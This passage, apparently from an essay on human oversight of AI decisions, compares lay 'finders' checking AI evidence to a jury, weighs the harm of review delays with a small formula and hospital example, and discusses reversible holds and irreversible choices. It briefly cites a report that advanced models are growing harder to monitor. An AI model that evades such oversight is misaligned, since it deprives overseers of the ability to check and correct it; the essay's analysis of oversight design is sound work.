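The finders in the benefits example read payslips and letters, which most adults can understand. Finding the facts is harder when an AI system has produced the evidence. Torpey mentions an American military analyst who used a chatbot that wrongly indicated a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. A panel that saw only the analyst's report could not have discovered the error. It would have needed the intelligence behind the claim, if there was any.

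Experts can do better than lay people at checking an AI system's work, but knowing the subject isn't always enough. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Non-experts in Carro's experiments did only modestly better than chance after hearing two AI systems argue.

People can sometimes confirm an AI's finding by ordinary means without following its reasoning, even if they would have missed the finding themselves. The residents of Flint did not need to understand machine learning to find out whether a pipe was defective, because a crew could dig it up and look. Similarly, a bank can telephone a supplier, and an investigator can visit a building.

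Other claims have no such test. Suppose a system reports that a shopkeeper is laundering money, based on a pattern across two million transactions, none of which looks suspicious by itself. An accountant could examine a sample, and engineers could check whether the conclusion holds when the data changes slightly. If neither method gives the finders their own grounds to believe the claim, they should answer "no", as jurors should when they can't follow the prosecutor's case. The system would then stay within its baseline authority.

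This answer is safe, but it may come to have serious drawbacks. Huq notes that machines can detect patterns that any human would miss, and a strict rule would stop an agency from acting on some that are real. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. This objection is the most likely to grow, and giving the finders more time won't solve it. They need evidence they can test without relying on the system that produced it.

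### When waiting does harm

If a jury can't agree that a burglar had a gun, he gets the shorter sentence. That may be unjust to the victim, and the burglar may offend again sooner, but the law treats leniency as the safer mistake. With an AI system, inaction is not always safer. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) warn in *AI and Human Oversight* that human review can delay urgent decisions, such as those in emergency medicine, and recommend matching the amount of oversight to the risk.

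The harm from waiting can also be spread over many people. Huq expected the early use of driverless cars to reduce the harm from traffic accidents dramatically. If he is right, people die each year because regulators are still looking for a perfect car, though nobody can identify which people earlier use would have saved.

A simple calculation shows when a pause is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it if it is, *H* the harm a wrong action does, and *D* the harm that delay does when the action is right. If the reviewer never blocks a correct action, waiting is better when

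q × c × H > (1 − q) × D.

Suppose a hospital's AI system orders emergency drugs and is wrong 5% of the time, and a doctor would catch 70% of the errors. Making the system wait for the doctor would stop a wrong drug in 3.5% of orders and delay a correct one in 95%. The hospital should therefore make it wait only if the delay does less than about 4% as much harm as the wrong drug. This may well be true for an antibiotic that can wait ten minutes, but it almost certainly isn't for a patient whose heart has stopped.

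Criminal law deals with urgency by letting the police arrest a suspect long before a jury hears the case, on much weaker evidence than a conviction needs, and a court can release him later. An AI system could have similar authority to take a temporary step at once, with a deadline for the human finding. A bank's system might freeze a suspicious transfer for an hour while someone telephones the customer. If nobody makes the finding in time, the transfer goes through. This answers the objection whenever a reversible step exists, as it probably does for most commercial and government decisions.

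The jury rule doesn't help when both available choices are irreversible. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship was within range of enemy aircraft, and investigators later blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Holding fire would have been right that day, but if the aircraft had been an attacker, the crew could have died. People made that decision without AI, and they still had no time for a careful finding. When an AI system has to make the same choice, someone must decide in advance which mistake it should risk, and the jury rule gives no guidance on that.
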